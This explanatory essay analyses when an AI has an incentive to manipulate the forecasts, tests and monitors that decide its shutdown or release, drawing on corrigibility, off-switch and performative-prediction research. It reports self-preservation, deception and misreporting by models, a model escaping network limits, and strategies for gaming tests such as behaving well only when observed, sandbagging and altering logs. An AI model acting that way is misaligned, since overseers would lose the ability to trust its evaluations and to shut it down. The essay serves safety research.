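# Incentives for an AI to manipulate forecasts that decide its own shutdown or continuation

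## How a forecast can decide whether an AI keeps running

Developers of AI systems often have to decide whether to run a system before they know how it will behave. The system may be a new model awaiting release or one already running that someone could switch off. A person or a machine predicts what the system will do, and it runs only if the forecast is reassuring. Banks similarly decide whether to lend by predicting default, and borrowers who know this can change their payment habits to look better to the bank. An AI that pursues goals could have a comparable reason to influence the forecast about itself, since it can do little for its goals once it is off. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work for the claim that self-preservation helps with almost any objective. Researchers in AI safety want to know when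 an AI has such a reason and how to design the forecasting to remove it.

The *judged system* is the AI whose shutdown or continuation depends on the forecast. The *forecaster* is whatever makes the forecast, which could be a person, a betting market, a monitoring program or another AI. *The evidence* is what the forecaster examines before making the forecast, such as test results, activity logs or the judged system's own answers.

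### The chain from action to shutdown

The arrangement has five steps.

1. The judged system acts. It answers a question, edits a file or runs a tool.
2. The action changes the evidence.
3. The forecaster reads the evidence and forecasts what the system will do, or how much harm it will cause.
4. A *decision rule* turns the forecast into shutdown or continuation. "Stop the system if the chance of serious harm is above 1%" is a decision rule.
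5. The result matters to the judged system's goals.

The AI has a reason to interfere only if every step holds. It would gain nothing by influencing a forecast that nobody acts on, or by avoiding a shutdown that it is indifferent to.

One form of the chain is a monitor that estimates the chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues propose a "guardrail", a component that predicts how likely a proposed action or answer is to cause specific harms and blocks it when the predicted harm is too high. Their guardrail withholds single outputs, but the same prediction could also trigger a shutdown. Monitors now in use mostly detect misconduct that has already begun, and people infer the risk of further harm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.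 The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

Tests before release are also forecasts. Developers do not always treat them that way, but OpenAI has begun to. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last reply, and have the new model replace it. The share of new replies that misbehave is their prediction for the new model in public use, and after launch they check it against real traffic. For GPT-5.4 they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction across several launches was off by a factor of 1.5. Some errors were much larger. "Calculator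 hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's traffic, against a prediction of 1.7. Williams and colleagues write that such estimates can inform the decision to release, which is the fourth step of the chain.

An operator could also ask a predictive model directly what the AI would do if given access to the company's servers. Bengio and colleagues argue that a suitable predictor could forecast an agent's plans and deceptions without having any goals itself. Such a forecast draws on anything the predictive model has read about the AI, which is much broader evidence than a set of test scores.

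### A release that tests decided

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, attributes the decision to poor results in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the model was not reliable enough to release, even though it had improved in other respects and finished difficult work without help more often. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)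 names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back, and describes a safety review that every model must pass before it advances to the next stage.

In this episode, test results decided whether a model was released. These accounts contain no evidence that the model tried to influence the tests, and if it did try, it failed. The deception that the testers found was in the model's reports to users about its own work. Nor did OpenAI shut the model down in the strict sense, since a model can keep running inside the company without a public release. But the decision resembled a shutdown decision based on a forecast, because people read evidence about the model's future conduct, judged the prospects too poor, and declined to release it.

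### Utility, forecasts and scores

Saying that a judged system would "gain" from a better forecast requires a definition of gain. A *goal-directed agent* is a system that chooses its actions for their results. Its *utility* is a number for how well an outcome serves its goals, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A system can meet these definitions without having an inner life. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that it is enough for a system to behave as if it reasoned strategically. Their example is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and switched the engine to a cleaner mode during them.

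Kovařík and colleagues also give a numerical example. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and will then use it 10,000 times, but only if no test catches it writing insecure code. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would rather write insecure code. A misaligned assistant gets a utility of 1 for each piece of insecure code it delivers in real use, and 0 if the company never uses it. Suppose for simplicity that secure code is also worth 0 to it.

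The assistant can expect far more utility if it can tell tests from real use. If it can, its best plan is to write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code afterwards, for a utility of 10,000. If it cannot, it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. A high rate would almost certainly be detected, and a rate of zero earns nothing. At the best rate, about 1 in 1,000, the assistant has a 37% chance of passing and would then write about ten pieces of insecure code, so its expected utility is roughly 3.7.

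A *probability forecast* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event or a hypothesis. In the same case, the company starts at 0.5 for "this assistant is misaligned". If a misaligned assistant would misbehave at a fixed rate of 1%, a thousand clean tests would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it can recognise tests, the correct forecast after a thousand clean results is still 0.5. If it cannot recognise them and misbehaves at the rate that serves it best, the correct forecast falls to about 0.27. The test results are identical in all three situations, but how much they should change the forecast depends on how the assistant chose its behaviour.

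Forecasters also need incentives, and the usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, which pays for forecasts in a way that makes honest reporting best. The simplest is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that a system will misbehave. If it reports 0.2, its expected penalty is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16. If it lowers the report to 0.05 to keep the system running, the expected penalty rises to 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825. The increase, 0.0225, is the square of 0.15, the amount by which it lowered the report. Any departure from the honest number, in either direction, raises the expected penalty, but a small departure raises it very little.

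Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with simpler baselines using a different proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the observed counts. Under both rules, honesty is the best strategy provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome, but a forecast that triggers a shutdown does affect it.

### Three routes of influence

An AI might manipulate the evidence used to judge it, as people often do with predictive models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra follow-up care to patients whom a model rates as likely to return, so a patient who wants the care has a reason to exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview. Similarly, an AI could deliberately give wrong answers on a test of dangerous skills, or behave well only when observed. The second strategy requires it to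 recognize when it is being observed, and ordinary tests are easy to recognize. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, against 5.4% for real user traffic and 5.1% for the simulated traffic described above, so more realistic tests do help. But newer models may be getting better at recognizing tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

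An AI can also exert influence after the forecaster has announced its number. Forecasts can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Fybish and Susnjak note that doctors who read a high predicted risk of death may withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Similarly, an AI that learns what its operators expect can act to confirm or refute the forecast, and it can try to sway how they respond, even if it never influenced the evidence behind the forecast.

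A system can also get a good forecast without interfering with anything, by being the kind of system that a competent forecaster predicts will behave well. Suppose the coding assistant that cannot tell tests from real use now places a little value on secure code in real use, because it prefers running to not running. The formula in Kovařík and colleagues' paper then puts the assistant's best rate of misbehaviour at exactly zero once a piece of secure code is worth about a thousandth as much to it as a piece of insecure code. The assistant still has bad preferences, but it behaves perfectly because even rare misbehaviour would show up in the tests often enough to lose it more than it gained.

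### Whose interests are at stake

The forecaster, like the system it judges, may have a stake in the outcome. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "disinterested" when it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Even a plain reward for accuracy can create such a stake. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who choose among candidate predictors by how small their errors were after deployment create pressure towards predictors that steer the world to fit their forecasts. Such a predictor might push towards shutdown because a system that is off is easy to predict.

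Human forecasters have a stake too, since a company that tests its own model also earns money from releasing it. Using outside forecasters removes that interest but makes forecasts somewhat less accurate, at least for now. When OpenAI repeated its simulations with public chat records, which any auditor could use, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with the company's own recent data.

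Preventing manipulation by the forecaster does not prevent manipulation by the system being judged, or vice versa. A judged system that controls the logs can mislead a forecaster with no stake in the outcome. If the forecaster benefits from shutdowns, its forecast can get a system shut down even when that system has no interest in its own survival. The forecaster and the judged system can also be the same system, as when operators ask a model to predict its own conduct.

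### Manipulation and legitimate influence

An AI can legitimately improve its forecast by becoming safer. Developers who train a model to stop lying want the predicted rate of lying to fall. The influence is legitimate when conduct improves along with the forecast, as when predicted misbehaviour drops from 10% to 2% and real misbehaviour drops with it. If real misbehaviour stays at 10%, the system has only changed how it looks, and it is manipulating the forecast if it does so because looking better keeps it running.

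A system can defeat checks on its behavior without intending to. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms in which the researchers tried to weed out fast replicators by checking replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others, which made the checks useless even though no organism had planned this. A forecaster's predictions can also go wrong after it comes into use without anyone manipulating it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

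Comparing a forecast with the AI's conduct does not settle every case, though. An AI could quietly make a hospital's records depend on it, until shutting it down really would endanger patients. A forecaster who then predicted great harm from a shutdown would be correct. The AI would not have deceived anyone about the facts or become any safer, but it would have made itself hard to turn off. Most people would want to count that as manipulation, but it can't be detected just by checking whether the forecast is accurate.

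The coding assistant, by contrast, behaves well, as forecast, but only because it cannot recognise a test. Kovařík and colleagues show how fragile this is. If real use is likely to contain some input that could never appear in a test, a misaligned system's best plan can be to comply in every test and wait for that input, and then no number of additional tests will catch it.

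## When an AI gains by changing what its forecaster sees

When a forecast decides whether an AI is shut down, an AI that prefers to keep running benefits from evidence that leads to a favourable forecast. This gives it an *instrumental preference* about the evidence, meaning that it wants the evidence to look a certain way only because that helps it get something else it wants. Whether an AI has such a preference, and how much it would give up to satisfy it, depends on what it values and on how its actions affect whether it is shut down.

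### Drawing the chain as a graph

Researchers can represent the chain from action to shutdown as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of a decision, the variables it affects and the agent's utility. An arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves the utility. For a judged system, the main line of the diagram is:

conduct → evidence → forecast → shutdown or continuation → utility

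Another arrow goes directly from conduct to utility, because making the evidence look better may take effort or interfere with the system's other work. An arrow also goes from the system's past record to the evidence, but none goes from present conduct to the past record, because present conduct can't change it.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. The definition compares an agent's expected utility with what it would be if the agent's decision stayed the same but one variable, X, took the value it would have had under a different decision, d. If the two differ for every optimal way of acting, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, the condition is E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where X_d is the value of X under d. For example, a system might behave well in a test and get a good forecast.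 It has an instrumental control incentive on the forecast if, given the same good behaviour but the forecast that bad behaviour would have produced, the operators would shut it down and it would lose utility as a result.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the agent has no incentive to change X. They also show that for any diagram that has one, one can choose numbers that create the incentive.

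The evidence, the forecast and the shutdown decision all lie on such a path, but the past record does not, even though a better record would help the system. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the lecturer can do nothing about it.

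The criterion also suggests a remedy, removing an arrow from the causal diagram. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It has an incentive to change its users' opinions, since people with stronger emotions may click more predictably. If designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original tastes, the path from users' opinions to its reward disappears. For a judged system, the equivalent would be a forecaster that reads only records the system cannot influence. Erasure, which randomly hides an AI's answer from the people who would act on it, also removes an arrow. However, the criterion covers only causal paths, and a system may also affect a forecast because the forecaster can predict what the system will do.

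An instrumental control incentive can be absent even when the path it requires exists. Suppose the operators stop any system whose predicted chance of serious harm exceeds 1%, and the forecast stands at 40%. If the system could lower the forecast only to 30%, it would gain nothing by trying. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives, because the diagram has no numbers in it. They add that the analyst has to know the causal relationships in advance, and that changing relationships are hard to represent in a diagram. An AI that discovers a way to edit its own logs in effect adds an arrow that is missing from its designers' diagram.

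### Having an incentive and acting on it

A strong incentive to improve the forecast does not prove that the AI acted for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention roughly as follows. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have served it just as well, had that action also been certain to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he had been certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if the car had been certain to burn anyway.

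The same graphical criterion applies to intention: an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. But an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on an outcome without intending it. Suppose an AI loses 2 units of utility by tidying its logs, gains 5 because tidy logs help its later work, and gains 1 because they produce a better forecast, for a total of 4. The AI has an instrumental control incentive on the forecast, since a worse forecast would lower its utility by 1. Yet by Ward and colleagues' definition it does not intend the better forecast. If it could have the benefit to its work without tidying, it would leave the logs alone and get 5, even though it would lose the better forecast. If the forecast were worth 3, tidying would yield 6, so the AI would tidy even if it could have the benefit to its work without doing so, and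 it would intend both outcomes.

Ward and colleagues turn this into a test that needs no access to the agent's thoughts. They make the outcome certain and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. When they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user had mentioned an apple. One could test a judged system the same way by assuring it of a favourable forecast whatever the evidence, though the system would have to believe the assurance.

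The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra remark probably made the danger more obvious, but a naive reading of the test would conclude that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. For someone designing a shutdown procedure, the incentive is usually more useful to look for, because it exists before the system has done anything.

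### What a better forecast is worth

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) supplies the numbers that the graph leaves out. In its model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave it alone, the agent's utility depends on its ordinary goal. If they press it, the agent gets a fixed utility for shutting down and less for doing anything else, so it always shuts down. This leaves open what the agent does beforehand to influence the programmers. When they act on a forecast, the agent can influence them by changing the evidence the forecast is based on.

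Their Theorem 1 is that if shutdown is worth too little, the agent will give up some of the value of continuing to make shutdown less likely. Let V be the value of continuing after honest conduct and s the value of shutdown. Honest conduct leads to continuation with probability p. Manipulation raises that probability by d but reduces the value of continuing to V − c. The proof takes four steps.

1. Honest conduct is worth pV + (1 − p)s.
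2. Manipulation is worth (p + d)(V − c) + (1 − p − d)s.
3. Subtracting the value of honesty from the value of manipulation leaves d(V − c − s) − pc.
4. This is positive whenever s is less than V − c − pc/d.

The expression in step 3 means that manipulation gives the agent an extra chance d of getting V − c instead of s, but lowers its payoff by c in the cases where it would have continued anyway.

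Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which shutdown is worth so much that the agent will accept a loss to cause it. Suppose another action also loses the agent c but lowers the probability of continuation by d. The same subtraction now gives d(s − V) − (p − d)c, which is positive whenever s is greater than V + (p − d)c/d. Soares and colleagues regard this as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot press its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm to persuade its programmers to press it. If a forecast controls the button, the agent could misbehave in tests to make the forecast worse.

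Suppose continuation is worth 10 to a judged system and honest conduct leads to shutdown with probability 0.6. Dressing up the evidence costs 1 and cuts that probability to 0.1. Spoiling the evidence also costs 1 and raises the probability to 0.9. If shutdown is worth 0, honest conduct is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, while dressing up the evidence is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The system would more than double its expected utility by manipulating the forecast. The best choice changes as shutdown becomes more valuable:

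| Value of shutdown | Honest conduct | Dressing up the evidence | Spoiling the evidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Dressing up |
| 5 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Dressing up |
| 9 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Honesty |
| 12 | 11.2 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Spoiling |

The AI gains by making the evidence look better whenever shutdown is worth less than 10 − 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 8.2. It gains by making the evidence look worse whenever shutdown is worth more than 10 + 0.1/0.3, or about 10.3. Honesty is its best option only between those values.

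If each kind of manipulation reduces the AI's utility by c, that window runs from 10 − 1.8c to 10 + c/3, so it narrows as c shrinks. Shutdown has to be worth between 9.82 and about 10.03 when c is 0.1, and between 9.982 and about 10.003 when c is 0.01. When c is zero, only a value of exactly 10 removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues note the same narrowing in their general model. A more capable AI will probably lose less utility by manipulating, so developers have to set the value of shutdown more precisely for the systems that are hardest to understand. Utility indifference is an attempt to keep the two values equal automatically.

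The model does not distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might make an extra effort to ensure that a program it creates will obey shutdown commands. This effort is a sacrifice that makes the programmers less likely to press the button, so it fits the conditions of Theorem 1, but the programmers would want the agent to make it. The theorem gives how much an agent would give up for a better forecast, whether or not its conduct improves.

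Later work extends the difficulty beyond a three-step model. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that act repeatedly with incomplete information and maximise a single stream of reward. It proves that no such reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a class of problems in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. Those requirements include obeying the shutdown button, neither preventing nor causing its use, and otherwise pursuing the ordinary goal.

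### Preferences about outcomes and about conduct

So far, the AI has cared about honesty only because of what it would lose by being honest. It might also care about its own conduct, and then the argument that it has reason to manipulate the forecast can fail.

In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes between an AI that chooses plans only by the state of the world after they are complete and one that also considers what happens along the way. Byrnes imagines an AI that scores each plan on two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and combines the scores. A plan to deceive the people who run it would score badly on control, however many paperclips it produced. Preferences about the future can concern more than one date. An AI that cares about the world in both the year 3000 and the year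 4000 still chooses by later outcomes, and staying running in the meantime would help it achieve nearly any such goal.

A commenter on the post objected that earlier researchers had not limited themselves to preferences about final states. In Soares and colleagues' model, utility depends on the first action, the observation and the second action, which together make up the whole history. Byrnes accepted the correction and reworded the post. The objection is mathematically correct, and it shows that a preference about conduct enters the model by raising the cost c. In the example above, with shutdown worth 0, the AI gains by making the evidence look better as long as c is less than about 5.6, so an AI that dislikes deception enough to make c equal 6 will stay honest.

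But that dislike protects the forecast only while the stakes are modest. If continuation is worth 100 instead of 10, honest conduct is worth 40 and deceiving the forecaster is worth 0.9 × 94 = 84.6, so the same AI will now deceive. An AI that refused to deceive whatever the stakes would not have this weakness, but it would still need to recognise every form of deception. That is why Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties are a good approach. An agent that wants to mislead its programmers, and is penalised for doing so, has a reason to look for ways to influence their beliefs that the definition of deception does not cover.

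Another commenter pressed Byrnes to state the proposal mathematically, arguing that vague ideas about corrigibility tend to fail when someone makes them concrete. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise a concept such as "the humans remain in control", and that the post was meant to rebut the claim that this line of research must fail. The rebuttal succeeds, because an AI's preference for manipulating its forecaster follows from its values and not from intelligence alone. Whether developers can reliably train an AI to have the right preferences about its own conduct is a separate question.

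An AI that cares only about the current step also has no reason to manipulate the forecast, since a later shutdown doesn't affect its utility. The diagram then has no arrow from shutdown to utility. If the AI gives some weight to the future, there is usually a threshold above which manipulation is worthwhile. Suppose that manipulating the evidence immediately lowers the AI's utility by 1, whatever follows, and that continuing adds 10 one step later. If the AI values the next step at a fraction γ of the present one, manipulation gains it 0.5 × 10γ = 5γ, which exceeds the loss when γ is above 0.2. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) has a more general result of this form. In its model, an agent has a positive incentive to take control from humans only if its γ is above some critical value.

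### Why useful agents tend to care

An AI that is indifferent to its future, or to whether it runs at all, would be safe in this respect. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that such an AI is hard to make useful, and proves three theorems that apply more widely than those of Soares and colleagues.

Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These options correspond to behaving honestly, making the evidence look better, and making it look worse, except that in the theorem manipulation has no downside for the agent. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably try to cause one. The conditions are mild. The agent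 must think at least one step ahead, prefer better chances of a better result, and have consistent preferences that do not depend on which other options are available. It must also be indifferent to manipulation as such, which is the condition that an AI with preferences about its conduct would violate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes explicit that the probabilities in this argument are the agent's own beliefs. An AI that wrongly believes altering its logs will sway the forecaster therefore has the same reason to alter them as an AI that believes this correctly.

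The First Theorem leaves open the possibility that an agent has no preference either way, but Thornley's Second Theorem makes that unlikely for an agent that is good at its job. Suppose an AI discovers facts and prefers finding more to finding fewer. It might run for a short time or a long time and find between 0 and 5 facts in either case, which gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three. By this reasoning, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in the rest it has a reason to want shutdown or to avoid it. A developer could make the AI indifferent to shutdown at one expected result, but the AI would have a preference again as soon as it expected to find one more fact.

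Thornley's Third Theorem shows that an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding AI would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which is the least patience we'd expect of a useful agent, and places no value on shutdown itself. It will then give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice, so developers cannot assume that manipulation won't be worth the AI's time.

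Thornley considers training the agent to dislike manipulation, but doubts that anyone could confirm that the training worked. Developers might reward an AI for not blocking access to its shutdown button, but it could still mislead people, make threats, build a decoy button or recruit other systems to help. After training against each of these, developers would not know whether the AI had learned a general aversion to manipulation or only an aversion to those specific tactics, or whether the aversion was strong enough to hold when the AI had an unusually good opportunity to manipulate.

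The Second and Third Theorems both assume that the agent can compare any two prospects: either it prefers one, or any small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. Thornley is exploring agents that lack this property. Such an agent could have no preference between a short run and a long one, and still have none after someone made the long one slightly better. Developers could also avoid the theorems' conclusions by making agents impatient, but this would make them less useful. The theorems don't rule out a useful AI that never manipulates its forecaster, but they do establish that any AI that never does so must violate at least one of their conditions. In a brief survey, Thornley finds no condition that developers could clearly get a useful agent to violate in a way that would keep it safe.

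### An AI that is unsure of its goal

Everything above assumes that the AI knows what it values. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to the human and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

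Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows the true value, the human will stop the action whenever it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 over acting at once by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

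This is a serious reply to the argument that an AI has an incentive to manipulate. A robot in this position benefits from the human's decision because the decision carries information, so it would also benefit from the human having accurate evidence. If it made the evidence look more favorable than it was, the human might approve a harmful action, which would be a loss for the robot too.

The reply depends on how reliable the human is. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting immediately only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it will wait only if e is below 0.05. If it is certain, it will not wait for anyone who might make a mistake. In this simple case, the robot defers only when it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. *A Game-Theoretic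 Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly treats deference as depending on the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

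incentive to wait = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

Responsiveness here means how much more likely the human becomes to permit the action as its value rises. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is very good or very bad. But developers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its judgement is of little use.

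The more basic condition is that the robot already wants what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes giving an AI that aim as a difficult open problem, and an AI with a different goal has no reason to treat a shutdown as useful information about its goal. Uncertainty also isn't enough if developers describe the goal badly. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. If it were unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, it would investigate, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The robot must also have no better way to learn about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if other sources of information exist, it might disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself.

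Forecasting also makes it harder to assume that the human knows enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes the model so that the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI may then have a reason to disable its off switch even if it shares the human's goal and the human is perfectly rational. In that model, a rational AI always defers to a human who is better informed than it is and never to one who is less informed. Between those cases, giving the human more information can make the AI less willing to defer. A forecaster working from test scores and activity logs will often know less about an AI's situation than the AI does, so even an AI that wanted only to help might have a reason to avoid a shutdown it considered a mistake.

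## Forecasts that alter the outcome they describe

An AI can influence a forecast by changing the evidence, but the forecast also influences what happens to the AI. If operators read that an AI will probably cause an incident and switch it off, the incident never happens. A *performative forecast* changes the probability of the event it predicts, and any forecast that can trigger a shutdown is meant to be performative. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those whose chances look poor, hoping the predictions will turn out wrong. An operator who switches off a dangerous AI also hopes to prevent the predicted outcome.

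The *reaction function* f gives the true probability of an event, f(p), after a forecaster announces probability p and people react. A *fixed point* is a forecast that remains correct once announced, so that f(p) = p. A forecast that does not affect the event has exactly one correct value, but a *performative* forecast, which does affect it, may have one, several, or none.

### Whether a correct forecast exists

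The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the economy it described.

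In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when it changes the outcome. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) treats both papers as responses to Merton. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the argument with a drawing of a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The reaction function f, which gives the resulting probability for each forecast, is a line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 1. The line must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, provided that f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. That meeting point is called a fixed point, and the forecast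 there is correct.

A shutdown threshold can make every possible forecast wrong, because the probability of an incident drops abruptly when the forecast reaches the threshold. Suppose that an AI left running causes an incident with probability 0.3, and that operators switch it off if the forecast is 0.2 or higher. Any forecast below 0.2 is too low, because the AI keeps running and the true probability is 0.3, while any other forecast is too high, because the operators switch the AI off and the true probability is 0. A forecaster who kept changing the forecast to match the last true probability would alternate between 0.3 and 0 forever.

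Critics of the 1954 theorem have long attacked its assumption of continuity. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, recounts Henshel's example of shoppers who will pay $39.99 for something but not $40. Henshel even suggested that the theorem might be correct but apply to no actual case.

Harel also considers people who set out to prove a forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show their coin first, and thought such behaviour unimportant in practice. Harel is less sure, and imagines wheat growers who produce less than an official economist predicts, at some cost to themselves, in order to discredit the economist, who controls their prices. An AI that could read forecasts about itself might similarly behave well after every unfavourable forecast that fell short of the shutdown threshold, until its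 operators stopped trusting the forecaster.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find randomised forecasts that are *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as predicted, however abruptly people react. In the threshold example, the forecaster could announce 0.2 a third of the time and a number just below 0.2 the rest of the time. The operators would then leave the AI running two-thirds of the time, and incidents would occur 0.3 × 2/3 = 20% of the time, which matches the average forecast.

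This wouldn't help the operators much. The true probability would be 0.3 after one announcement and 0 after the other, and chance alone would decide whether the AI ran. Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be almost useless. If an event's probability always becomes whatever the forecaster announces, a forecaster who announces 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but provides no information.

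Operators can remove the jump themselves by responding gradually. Suppose they switch the AI off with probability p when the forecast is p. Then f(p) = 0.3(1 − p), and the fixed point is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.231. At that forecast they switch the AI off 23.1% of the time, so the remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.769, or about 0.231. Few operators would decide by lottery, but a committee that becomes more likely to vote for shutdown as the forecast rises would produce a similar curve.

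### What a scored forecaster reports

There may be a correct forecast that the forecaster has no reason to announce. Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in a 2020 paper that distinguishes two standards for a forecast. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes that this one causes. It is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it causes. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, where the honest report has a better expected score than any other, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, meaning the forecasts that are still correct after they are announced.

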